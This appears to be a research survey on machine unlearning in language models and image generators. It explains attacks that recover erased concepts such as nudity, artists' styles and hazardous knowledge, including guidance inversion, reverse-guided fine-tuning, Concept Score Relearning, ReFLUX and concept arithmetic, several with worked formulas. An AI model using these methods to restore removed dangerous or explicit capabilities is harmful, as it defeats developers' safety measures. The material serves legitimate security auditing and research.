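# Recovering unlearned capabilities from a model's residual knowledge

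## Removing a capability, and what is needed to bring it back

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen data or concept. The target might be a person's address, the plot of a novel, dangerous technical knowledge or a painter's style. Developers apply unlearning to both language models and image generators, usually by giving the trained model a short round of extra training and then checking that the target no longer appears in its output. Researchers have since found many ways to make the target reappear, often without using the data from which the model first learned it. It is therefore unclear whether unlearning removed anything from these models or only kept the target out of their output.

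Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. A language model can still recite this data after the company has deleted the file. Copyright came next, with the New York Times suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The legal pressure is real but unsettled. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court challenge later undid the fine.

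Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get round the training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning would be a deeper defence, since no prompt can extract knowledge that a model no longer contains. Makers of image generators had a similar problem. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone could switch it off because the code was public. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore proposed removing the unwanted concept from the weights, the numbers that define the model. They wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This claim turned out to be false, and unlearning is of little use as a security measure unless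 such claims are true.

The obvious alternative to unlearning is to delete the offending data and train again, but few developers do this. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report in *Who's Harry Potter?* that the original training of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, took over 184,000 hours of processing time on GPUs, the chips used to train such models. Their unlearning procedure took about one GPU-hour. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was retrained on filtered images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours and did not work especially well. On 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

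One scheme reduces the compute needed by splitting the training data into pieces, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the models whose data includes something to be deleted. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), its overhead is still too high for large language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds that a developer has to set up such a scheme before training, and most models that need unlearning have already been trained.

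### The retrained reference

Even when nobody retrains, the model that retraining would have produced serves as the standard. Call the full training data D. The forget set F is the part whose influence has to go, and the retain set R is everything else. A model trained from scratch on R alone is the retrained reference. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and the formal definitions compare probability distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when the unlearned model has the same distribution as the retrained reference. It is approximate when

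distance(unlearned model, retrained reference) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ. The measure may look at the weights or only at behaviour. One popular choice, borrowed from the theory of differential privacy, requires that for every set S of possible outcomes

Pr[unlearned ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε and δ close to zero, no test can reliably tell the two apart.

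A retrained reference model, which never trained on a given document, may still answer some questions about it partly right by inferring from the rest of its training data. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a lower score is not always better. An unlearned model that refuses every question on a subject gets the lowest possible score there, which makes it easy to distinguish from the reference.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used invented data to make the reference easy to train. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, and fine-tuned a language model (trained it a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. No real text mentions them, so the model learns about them only from the fine-tuning, and training the reference takes one more small run on the retain set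 alone.

TOFU's forget quality score starts with a ratio for each question in the forget set: the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether these ratios are distributed differently in the unlearned model and the reference model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That is a fairly generous standard, since a high p-value means only that one test on one statistic found no difference. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses TOFU, including its reference model.

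Most real requests, such as one to remove nudity or a branch of hacking, come with no list of training examples. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can omit records that contributed to the capability. Without a full list, nobody can say which data the reference should leave out. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues would call such work suppression, editing or alignment rather than "unlearning", although the looser use of the word is widespread.

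The standard also has a more technical difficulty, because developers now train models in stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the same stages in different orders diverge under the same unlearning procedure. The damage to their arithmetic scores varied by over 20% depending on the order. A method that uses only the forget set, with no record of that order, cannot always match the reference model.

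### How developers remove things from language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the training text more probable. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, which carries what the layers so far have computed about the token in its context. Unlearning methods target either the output probabilities or the hidden states.

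Gradient ascent is the bluntest of these methods. It reverses the usual training objective, adjusting the weights to make text in the forget set less likely. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* as a privacy remedy that needs no retraining. It has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model, so most versions add ordinary training on the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* proposes a successor whose objective diverges far more slowly.

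Eldan and Russinovich objected to gradient ascent for a different reason. If the text to be unlearned has Harry Potter introducing himself, penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "My name is" will mostly damage the way it handles introductions. Their method instead trains the model towards substitute predictions. They used GPT-4 to help compile about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the novels, with generic replacements ("Quidditch" became "Skyball"). The original model predicted how the text would continue with these replacements in place, and they trained it to make much the same predictions on the real text. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 training steps, while scores on general benchmarks fell by little more than two points at most.

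They published the result, and the model, usually called Who Is Harry Potter, became a popular target for attacks. It is a rather loose benchmark. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) that it has no standard set of questions, and that how easy it is to attack depends on the prompt format.

Preference training towards "I don't know" pairs each question in the forget set with a refusal and trains the model to give that refusal. Some versions explicitly train the model to prefer the refusal to the true answer. Maini and colleagues used a hundred wordings of the refusal so that the model would not learn a single stock phrase. The objective rewards a change in the model's output but does not measure what knowledge remains in its weights.

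Neither gradient ascent nor refusal training worked well on TOFU. When the task was to forget 1% of the fictitious authors, none of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried raised the forget-quality p-value to 0.05. A few methods did on larger forget sets, but they left the model unusable.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the hidden states. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets it out, the method picks a layer and a random direction u, and fine-tunes the model to make the following sum small:

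‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h_original(retain text)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at that layer, c sets the length of the random vector, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. The hidden state moves towards a meaningless point on forget text, which leaves later layers with little usable information, but it stays where it was on all other text.

Li and colleagues tested an early form of the idea, which pushed hidden states away from those of an "expert" and towards those of a "novice". Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions.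 Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its performance on ordinary virology and computer security fell sharply.

The researchers also tried to recover the knowledge. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states did barely better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, to answer in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. This was respectable evidence of removal for early 2024. But the prompt search covered only one question from each of two fields, and neither test changed the model's weights.

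### How developers remove things from image generators

The image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, and subtracting part of that noise leaves a slightly clearer image for the next step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, and cross-attention layers match those vectors to regions of the image.

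The network can make its prediction with the prompt or without it, and generators use both. Write ε(x, c) for the noise it predicts in image x given prompt c, and ε(x) for its prediction with no prompt. The difference between them is the guidance, the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Generators exaggerate it by using

ε(x) + α · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)], with α greater than 1,

and the image comes out closer to the prompt.

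Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues proposed in place of the filter, reverses the guidance. It fine-tunes a copy of the model until the copy's prediction for a name such as "Van Gogh" matches the original's prediction pushed away from Van Gogh. This training needs only the name of the concept, not pictures of it. *CRCE* (2025) classes the method as self-distillation, in which a model trains on targets produced by itself or by an altered copy of itself. Developers can restrict the change to the cross-attention layers, which suits a named painter's style, or apply it to the other layers, which suits something like nudity that can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

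Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the two weight matrices in a cross-attention layer through which the prompt acts on the image, the key and value matrices. For each matrix W they minimise

Σ ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·c\*‖² + Σ ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

with the first sum over the concepts to erase and the second over concepts to preserve. A painter's name, cᵢ, then yields what a bland word such as "art", c\*, used to yield. The problem has an exact solution, the edit takes less than a minute, and it can remove about 100 artists before the pictures deteriorate. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE among its baselines.

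The edit changes only cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt influences the image. This is a concern because, according to the earlier work on ESD, layers outside cross-attention contribute to how a car looks whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

### Suppression and erasure

When asked in English who Harry Potter is, the Who Is Harry Potter model answers that he is a British actor, writer and director, so the unlearning appears to have worked. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that when asked in Russian, the model, with the same weights, described him as a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels and went on to identify Dumbledore and Snape.

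This is suppression: the capability no longer shows in ordinary use, but the weights can still produce it. Erasure would mean that the weights help no more in producing it than those of a retrained reference model. Residual knowledge is whatever the unlearned model holds beyond that reference, and a recovery attack is any procedure that makes the removed capability show again. The Russian question is among the recovery attacks that take the least effort.

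*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the gap for image models. An erasure method typically ensures that the probability of the unwanted image is zero for a limited list of prompts, such as "a photo of a church", but guarantees nothing about other prompts or slightly different weights. The paper concludes that if a small change to the weights and the prompt raises the probability above zero, the method never really removed the concept. This conclusion is a little hasty, because the argument doesn't define "small", and fine-tuning on a few photographs of churches might well teach churches to a model that had never seen one. The comparison with a retrained reference is meant to detect that case.

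Still, the suspicion is well founded, and it also applies to methods designed to remove knowledge outright. Ren and colleagues find neither a theoretical guarantee nor direct experimental evidence that gradient ascent removes the influence of data from a language model.

### What the attacker holds

Papers on recovery often stress that the attack works without the original training data, but what the attacker has instead varies widely. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) brought back 50% of the unlearned TOFU facts in one model and 90% in another. They used no further training and no forget set, but they could compare against the model from before unlearning. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes an attack that starts from images of the erased concept and fits a new word to them. In the most extreme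 case, Chen and colleagues optimised an input until the model produced an answer they had fed into the optimisation, and this worked on models that had never trained on the answer.

The table sorts attacks by what the attacker uses. In every row after the first, the attacker uses something in addition to the unlearned weights. The last column shows whether this extra material could account for the recovery by itself.

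| What the attacker holds | An example of its use | Could it supply the target by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned weights alone | Rounding the weights to lower precision, one of the recoveries that Chen and colleagues list | No |
| The target's name | Fine-tuning that pushes the model's predictions back towards the name, as Liu and Zhang did | Hardly; a name carries very little information |
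| The original model | Comparing hidden states before and after unlearning, then reversing the shift (Xiang and colleagues) | Yes; the original model has the whole capability |
| A few examples of the target | Fitting a new word, or the weights themselves, to a handful of images (Liu and Zhang) | In part |
| The known answers | Optimising an input until the model gives the answer (Chen and colleagues) | Yes |
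| Text or images unrelated to the target | Ordinary fine-tuning on other material, also on the list of Chen and colleagues | No |

Every attack in the following sections fits in this table, some in more than one row. The rows also differ in who could mount the attack. Someone who has the original model has little need to repair the unlearned one, so attacks in the row that requires the original are mainly useful as audits. This is also true for outsiders when the developer published the original first, as happened with Llama-2 and Stable Diffusion.

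## Reversing the guidance that erased a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) reverses the guidance for a concept but does not necessarily destroy the concept, so anyone who knows about the reversal can try to undo it. Guidance inversion attempts this by pushing the unlearned model's predictions in the opposite direction. If the attack recovers the concept using the unlearned model's predictions, the concept must still be in that model's weights, but an attack that uses the original model's predictions may only be copying the concept from the original.

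### The ESD objective and its inverse

Call the original model o and the unlearned model u, so that ε_o(c) is the original's noise prediction with the prompt c and ε_o(∅) its prediction with an empty prompt. Gandikota and colleagues derive their objective from a statement about probabilities. They want the unlearned model to make an image x less likely the more strongly the original associates x with c:

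P_u(x) ∝ P_o(x) / P_o(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule replaces P_o(c | x) with quantities that the model can estimate. The training target for the noise prediction is then

ε_u(c) ← ε_o(∅) − η · [ε_o(c) − ε_o(∅)]

The bracketed term is the guidance, now subtracted. In each training step, the copy makes a partly denoised image from the prompt c. The frozen original then predicts the noise in that image twice, with the prompt and without it. These two predictions give the target, and the step adjusts the copy's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%.

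Their paper stops at the objective. The following algebra is not in it, but needs only two assumptions: that the training reaches its target exactly, and that the unprompted prediction stays the same, so that ε_u(∅) = ε_o(∅). Subtracting the unprompted prediction from both sides of the objective gives

ε_u(c) − ε_u(∅) = −η · [ε_o(c) − ε_o(∅)]

and rearranging gives

ε_o(c) = ε_u(∅) − [ε_u(c) − ε_u(∅)] / η

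Every term on the right-hand side comes from the unlearned model, so an attacker with its weights, the name of the concept and the value of η could work out what the original model would have predicted.

A real prediction is a long list of numbers, but this example uses just one. Suppose the original predicts 1 without the prompt and 3 with it, so the guidance is 2. With η = 1, ESD trains the copy to predict 1 − 2 = −1. The attacker sees 1 and −1, and computes 1 − (−1 − 1)/1 = 3. With η = 3, the copy learns to predict −5, and the attacker computes 1 − (−5 − 1)/3, which is also 3. Under these assumptions, a stronger erasure is no harder to undo. The attacker would hardly need to know η either, because it only scales the guidance, and users can already choose a generator's guidance scale. A negative scale would reverse the flipped guidance.

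The inversion fails when η = 0 because its formula divides by zero. The target is then the unprompted prediction, 1, whether the original model's prompted prediction was 3 or 300, so an exact fit to it would retain none of the guidance for that prompt. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) resembles this case because the bland phrase it substitutes is unrelated to the guidance for the concept. With no flip to reverse, a recovery has to exploit an imperfect edit, other prompts, or the layers that the edit did not change.

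In practice the two assumptions hold only roughly. If the unprompted prediction drifts by some amount d, the inversion is off by d · (1 + 1/η). In the example with η = 1, a drift from 1 to 1.5 makes the attacker compute 4 instead of 3. Tests by Gandikota and colleagues suggest that such side effects are large. They erased ten object classes, one per model, using the version of ESD that changes layers outside cross-attention. A classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on images of the erased class, but it also fell to 63.2% on images of the other nine classes. The fit was sometimes poor as well. The classifier still recognised 54.2% of the church images, compared with 73.8% before, and in some of them the erasure had removed little more than the crosses. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), a study of backdoors, describes a later variant of ESD that adds guidance towards a replacement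 concept. An attacker would have to subtract that guidance too.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) estimates the height of a barrier between an unlearned model's ordinary behaviour and the erased concept. Across 31 unlearned models, the mean was 257.6 for ESD, 145.9 for UCE and only 4.2 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the weights unchanged and applies negative guidance while the image forms. The paper concludes that fine-tuning drives the concept out of the model's predictions, which would mean that ESD leaves less behind than this algebra suggests. But a flipped prediction would also produce a high barrier. In the example, an erasure with η = 1 moves the prediction from 3 to −1, while an erasure with η = 0 moves it only half as far, to 1, yet only the second destroys the information. The barrier may therefore be a good guide to how hard a model is to steer back, but it is a poor measure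 of how much information about the concept remains in the weights.

### Reverse-guided fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang trained the reversal into the weights. For each erased concept c they chose a broader, related concept b. If c was "a photo of a church", b might be "a photo of a building". They then fine-tuned the unlearned model until its prediction for the church prompt matched

ε(b) + γ · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

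where γ sets the strength. This is the ESD target with the sign changed, and with the prediction for a building in place of the unprompted one. The fine-tuning changed the attention layers for about 200 steps. It needed no photographs of churches, unlike the other attack in their paper, which recovers a concept from a few example images.

They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ten classes Gandikota and colleagues had used, including churches, golf balls, French horns and tench (a fish). The table shows how often a standard image classifier recognised the intended object.

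| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% |

The paper's prose gives 59.03% for the last figure, but the scores for the ten classes do average 48.80%.

After ESD, the classifier recognised no images in nine of the ten classes and only 4.75% of the churches, so the erasure looked thorough. After the attack, it recognised every French horn and 95.25% of the golf balls. Recovery from UCE varied much more between classes. French horns rose from 2.5% to 99.25%, but tench rose only from zero to 4.5%, against 68% in the original model. UCE had hardly removed golf balls, which went from 68.5% before the attack to 90.5% after it.

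Liu and Zhang also erased the styles of five painters and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how closely the images matched a description of the style. With ESD, the average score fell from 0.219 to 0.093, and the attack brought it back to 0.217. With UCE, the five painters' scores average 0.211 before the erasure, 0.100 after it and 0.259 after the attack, although the paper gives the first two averages as 0.245 and 0.115. Restoring the cassette player, the only concept they timed, took an average of 369 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

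### Whose predictions supply the target

These results are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear which model produced the predictions in the target. Its formula labels that model θ, the unlearned model θ′ and the model after the attack θ″, so θ is most naturally read as the original model. But an earlier passage uses θ for a model that already satisfies the erasure condition, and the discussion of results attributes the attack to "internal noise-prediction signals within the erased models".

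The two readings give very different targets. Take the earlier example, where the unprompted prediction is 1 and the prediction for the church is 3, and add a prediction of 2 for the building. With γ = 1, the original model gives a target of 2 + (3 − 1) = 4, which is in the direction of the church and somewhat beyond it. A model that ESD has erased exactly, with η = 1, predicts −1 for the church, so its target is 2 + (−1 − 1) = 0. This is on the opposite side of the unprompted prediction from the church, and a larger γ would move it further away. The sign in the formula would therefore have to be negative for an exactly erased teacher. A positive sign can help only if the teacher's guidance still points at least partly towards the church.

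The ESD results therefore favour the original as the teacher. Amplifying a flipped signal seems unlikely to have taken French horns from zero to 100%. The UCE results are more ambiguous. Golf balls and churches, which had survived the edit best, were among the classes with the highest scores after the attack, as would be expected if it amplified a remnant in the unlearned model. Tench stopped at 4.5%, which would also be odd if the original was supplying the targets. But French horns had almost vanished under UCE and still came back nearly completely.

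If the teacher was the unlearned model, the attack is strong evidence of residual knowledge, since the attacker contributed little more than two short phrases. If the teacher was the original model, the experiment shows that a model with the concept can teach it to one without it in about 200 steps, and the attack requires access to the original model as well as the target's name. In that case, a reference model retrained with no churches in its data might learn from the same teacher too. If the unlearned model learned churches much faster than the reference did, its weights must have retained something, but Liu and Zhang's results do not include that comparison.

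### Concept Score Relearning

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, use almost the same target but say openly that it comes from the original model, so their method is not, in their words, "an erased-model-only attack". They argue that needing the original model is realistic for unlearned versions of public models, since anyone can still download the original.

The original has two jobs. It first generates 40 images from the name of the concept, which the authors call anchors. The attack adds noise to these images, and the original then predicts the noise in each with the prompt and without it. From these predictions the attack builds the target

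ε_o(∅) + η · [ε_o(c) − ε_o(∅)]

and trains the unlearned model to match it on the same noisy images. Here η is the strength of the restoration. At η = 1 the target is simply the original's prediction for the concept, and larger values exaggerate the guidance.

Tae and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. FLUX predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction in which an image moves between pure noise and a finished picture. The difference between FLUX's prompted and unprompted predictions still gives a guidance direction, so the formula still applies. The attack took about 2.4 minutes for Stable Diffusion and 5 minutes for FLUX on one data-centre GPU.

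Their main test used six erasure methods and counted the images in which a detector found explicit nudity. The table gives the averages and the rate for the original models.

| Generator | Original model | After erasure | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 52.28% | 8.60% | 40.29% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.65% | 7.60% | 50.47% |

The attack had similar success with harmless concepts. For everyday things such as fruit, cars and towers, a classifier recognised the target in 1% of images from Stable Diffusion after ESD, and in 56% after the attack. For FLUX, the figures were 10% and 51%. Picasso's style also came back strongly, but Van Gogh's recovered only weakly on FLUX, where the classifier recognised it in an average of 22% of images.

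On FLUX, the attacked models produced explicit images more than twice as often as the original did. Undoing the erasure would only bring the rate back to about 20%, so the attack must have done more than that. Some of the excess comes from the exaggerated guidance. In a separate test on ESD-erased models, training towards the original's plain predictions (η = 1) produced rates of only 17.89% on Stable Diffusion and 10.88% on FLUX, compared with 32.98% and 38.25% for the exaggerated target. A recovery rate above the original's therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the weights retained more of the concept.

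The anchor images mattered just as much. When Tae and colleagues replaced them with landscapes but still used the original model's guidance towards the erased concept, the rate fell from 32.98% to 10.53% on Stable Diffusion and from 38.25% to 2.81% on FLUX. The ESD-erased FLUX model had a rate of 3.51% before any attack, so the landscapes led to no recovery on FLUX. Each figure comes from a single run on one erased concept, but the gaps are large.

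This result also limits what an attacker could do with guidance inversion alone. The algebra applies to any noisy image the model processes, but the landscape test suggests that guidance restored on unrelated images doesn't carry over well to images of the concept. Tae and colleagues got suitable images from the original model. An attacker who has only the unlearned model can't get pictures of churches just by prompting it, and would need a few examples from elsewhere or another way to make the model generate them.

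Concept Score Relearning shows that the erasure creates no lasting obstacle to fine-tuning, which matters to anyone releasing such a model. It does not show that the unlearned weights still hold the concept, because the original model supplies both the images and the predictions and might also teach the concept to a reference model retrained without it. The same limit applies to Liu and Zhang's attack if its teacher is the original model.

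### ReFLUX and the need for a control

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReFLUX, an attack that combines reversed guidance with a method specific to the image generator FLUX. FLUX processes the prompt's words and the image's patches together in its attention layers, where attention weights determine how much each patch draws on each word. Jiang and colleagues found that the erasure methods they tried on FLUX worked largely by lowering the weights on the target word. For example, erasing "soccer" stopped the patches where a football should have appeared from drawing on that word.

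Simply training those attention weights back up to recover the concept ruins the images. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the weight on one word can approach 1 only if the underlying scores grow without limit. ReFLUX therefore penalises very large values and rewards attention that stays spread out. It also adds a reversed-guidance target like the one in Concept Score Relearning, and a term that keeps the rest of the picture stable. The trained add-on is only 3.57 megabytes. In a test on celebrities' faces, reversed guidance alone recovered 67.1% of the erased identities, and the full method recovered 92.4%.

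Jiang and colleagues write that the teacher in their guidance target has "the original parameters". These could be the parameters of the model before erasure or of the unlearned model before the attack, an ambiguity also found in Liu and Zhang's paper.

They did, however, run a control that most work on recovery lacks, by attacking the original FLUX model, from which nothing had been erased. The share of test prompts for which it produced nudity rose from 44.04% to 100%, so the attack clearly does more than reverse erasure. On the erased models, the rate after the attack was between 72.47% and 99.08%. These rates don't measure recovery alone, since they are well above the unattacked original's 44.04%. One of the erased models also scored 44.04% before the attack, so its erasure had not reduced the rate.

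The size of the effect also depends on who runs the attack. Jiang and colleagues report that ReFLUX raised the nudity rate of an ESD-erased FLUX model from 21.10% to 86.24%. When Tae and colleagues compared ReFLUX with their own attack, using a broadly similar detector count, it raised the rate only from 23.86% to 25.61%. The erased models, prompts and settings differed, and either team may have tuned its own method better. A developer who tried only ReFLUX in the second set-up could easily have concluded that the erasure was secure, even though Concept Score Relearning restored the erased concept.

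### Rebuilding guidance from other prompts

In *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) recover erased concepts without the original model or any training. They rely on guidance being roughly additive. If g(c) is the guidance for prompt c, then g("sports car") is close to g("car") + g("fast"). Many generators let users add the guidance for some prompts and subtract it for others, so an attacker using one of them doesn't need access to the weights.

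Their central hypothesis is that erasure changes the guidance mostly in the neighbourhood of the erased prompt. They model the unlearned model's guidance as a mixture:

g_u(c) = λ(c) · y + (1 − λ(c)) · g_o(c)

Here y is the replacement that the erasure method installs, and λ(c) is the degree to which the erasure has affected prompt c. It is close to 1 at the erased prompt and falls towards zero for prompts further away. If "zebra" is the erased concept, "a cake in the shape of a zebra" is further away, and "a cake" further still. The attacker computes

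g_u("a cake in the shape of a zebra") − g_u("a cake")

and adds the result to the guidance for an ordinary prompt such as "zebra standing in the field". The cake cancels out, leaving an approximation of the lost guidance for a zebra.

This example uses invented numbers to show how good the approximation has to be. Suppose the original model's guidance is 2 for the zebra, 5 for the cake and 7 for the zebra-shaped cake, and ESD flips the zebra's guidance to −2. Suppose also that λ is 0.1 for the zebra-shaped cake and zero for the plain one. The unlearned model's guidance for the zebra-shaped cake is then 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 7 = 6.1. Subtracting the plain cake's guidance of 5 leaves 1.1, which is just over half of the zebra's original guidance and has the correct sign. Repeating this with other concepts in place of the cake, such as a song about a zebra, can add to the signal.

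Petsiuk and Saenko prove that the approximation becomes exact as the detour moves infinitely far from the erased concept, provided that the guidance remains additive. Real prompts are unlikely to meet both conditions, so the argument depends on the experiments. They tested 15 objects and characters, including churches, golf balls, zebras and the robot R2-D2. They counted how many images matched the concept's name better than a chosen share of the original model's images did. The attacks raised this number at every threshold. Against ESD and UCE, it rose many times over, in some cases from no images to several.

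One of their attacks depends on an unfinished erasure. It targets methods that train the name of a concept to behave like an anchor, for example "zebra" like "horse". If the erasure has left the anchor alone, subtracting it gives

g_u("zebra") − g_u("horse") = (1 − λ) · [g_o("zebra") − g_o("horse")]

with λ measured at "zebra". When λ is 0.9, a tenth of the difference between a zebra and a horse survives, and the attacker can amplify it. When λ is exactly 1, nothing survives, just as nothing survives an exact ESD erasure with η = 0. The experiments fit this account. For an erasure method called Ablating Concepts, which uses such anchors, Petsiuk and Saenko doubled the training from 100 steps to 200, and their attacks became weaker, though they still worked.

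Concept arithmetic is better evidence of residual knowledge than any of the fine-tuning attacks, even though its images are less impressive. The attacker has only the unlearned model and some words, so the recovered concept must come from the model. However, there is no comparison with a model retrained without the concept. A model that had never seen a zebra might produce a similar image from what it knew about horses and stripes, and a classifier might accept it. That explanation is less plausible for a French horn or a petrol pump.

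Petsiuk and Saenko suggest that a defence would have to change the guidance for all prompts, not only those near the target. Their one-page summary contrasts local erasure with a global rule that subtracts the original zebra guidance from every prompt. By their own arithmetic, though, that rule would not stop the attack. In the example, it would lower the guidance for the cake from 5 to 3 and for the zebra-shaped cake from 7 to 5, so the difference would still be 2. An effective defence has to remove the zebra from prompts that contain one, leave other prompts alone, and detect the zebra in every indirect description an attacker might invent.

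## Training on the model's own outputs

Concept arithmetic gets an erased concept out of the unlearned model's predictions but leaves the model as it was. An attacker who wants the capability back for good can train on those predictions instead. The standard technique is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make cheaper versions of large models. If the teacher gives answer i the probability qᵢ and the student gives it pᵢ, training minimises

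KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero only when the two models agree on every answer. These probabilities contain more than the teacher's top answer, and the extra information can include memorised data. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers learned sets of labelled examples by heart. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities also learned something about memorised examples that they had never seen.

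Unlearning changes a model's outputs, so a student trained to match an unlearned teacher should copy the suppression. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, it learns nothing. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for answer i is pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that answer, and this is zero while the two agree. To recover a capability, self-distillation must therefore alter the outputs before training on them, as reverse-guided fine-tuning does with guidance.

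### Correcting an unlearned classifier's labels

*Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Membership Recall Attack, which tries to recover the class of each forgotten image from an unlearned image classifier. The attack treats the unlearned model's wrong labels as noise. It does not need the original model, but it does need the forgotten images, mixed with ordinary test images and without labels.

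The attack alternates between two steps. In the first, it overlays pairs of images, usually with one image dominating, and trains a student model on the labels that the unlearned model gives these blends. Because the images are blended, the unlearned model seldom receives a forgotten image in exactly the form it learned to mislabel. After the first pass, the training targets mix the unlearned model's probabilities with the student's own.

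In the second step, both models label all the unblended images, and the attack multiplies their probabilities for each class. It then selects the same number of images for each class, taking those with the highest products, and trains the student on them as examples of that class. This equal quota can bring back a class that the unlearned model never predicts. Suppose the model assigns a photograph of a cat 70% for "dog" and 20% for "cat", and assigns pictures of ships and lorries 1% for "cat". The photograph still ranks near the top for "cat", so the attack selects it. If the attacker has the unlearned model's weights, the attack also trains that model on the selected images.

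Sui and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on four image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes. The other two contain photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. The original classifiers had labelled every forgotten image correctly. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten images, with accuracy on the test images in brackets, for SalUn, a method that concentrates its changes on the weights most relevant to the forget set.

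| Collection | After unlearning | After the attack, without the weights | After the attack, with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7% (48.6%) | 61.5% (69.7%) | 99.7% (82.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% (41.0%) | 35.8% (52.2%) | 94.5% (56.4%) |
| Pets | 12.8% (70.6%) | 71.2% (77.8%) | 94.8% (84.9%) |
| Flowers | 26.7% (49.6%) | 42.9% (59.9%) | 91.5% (85.7%) |

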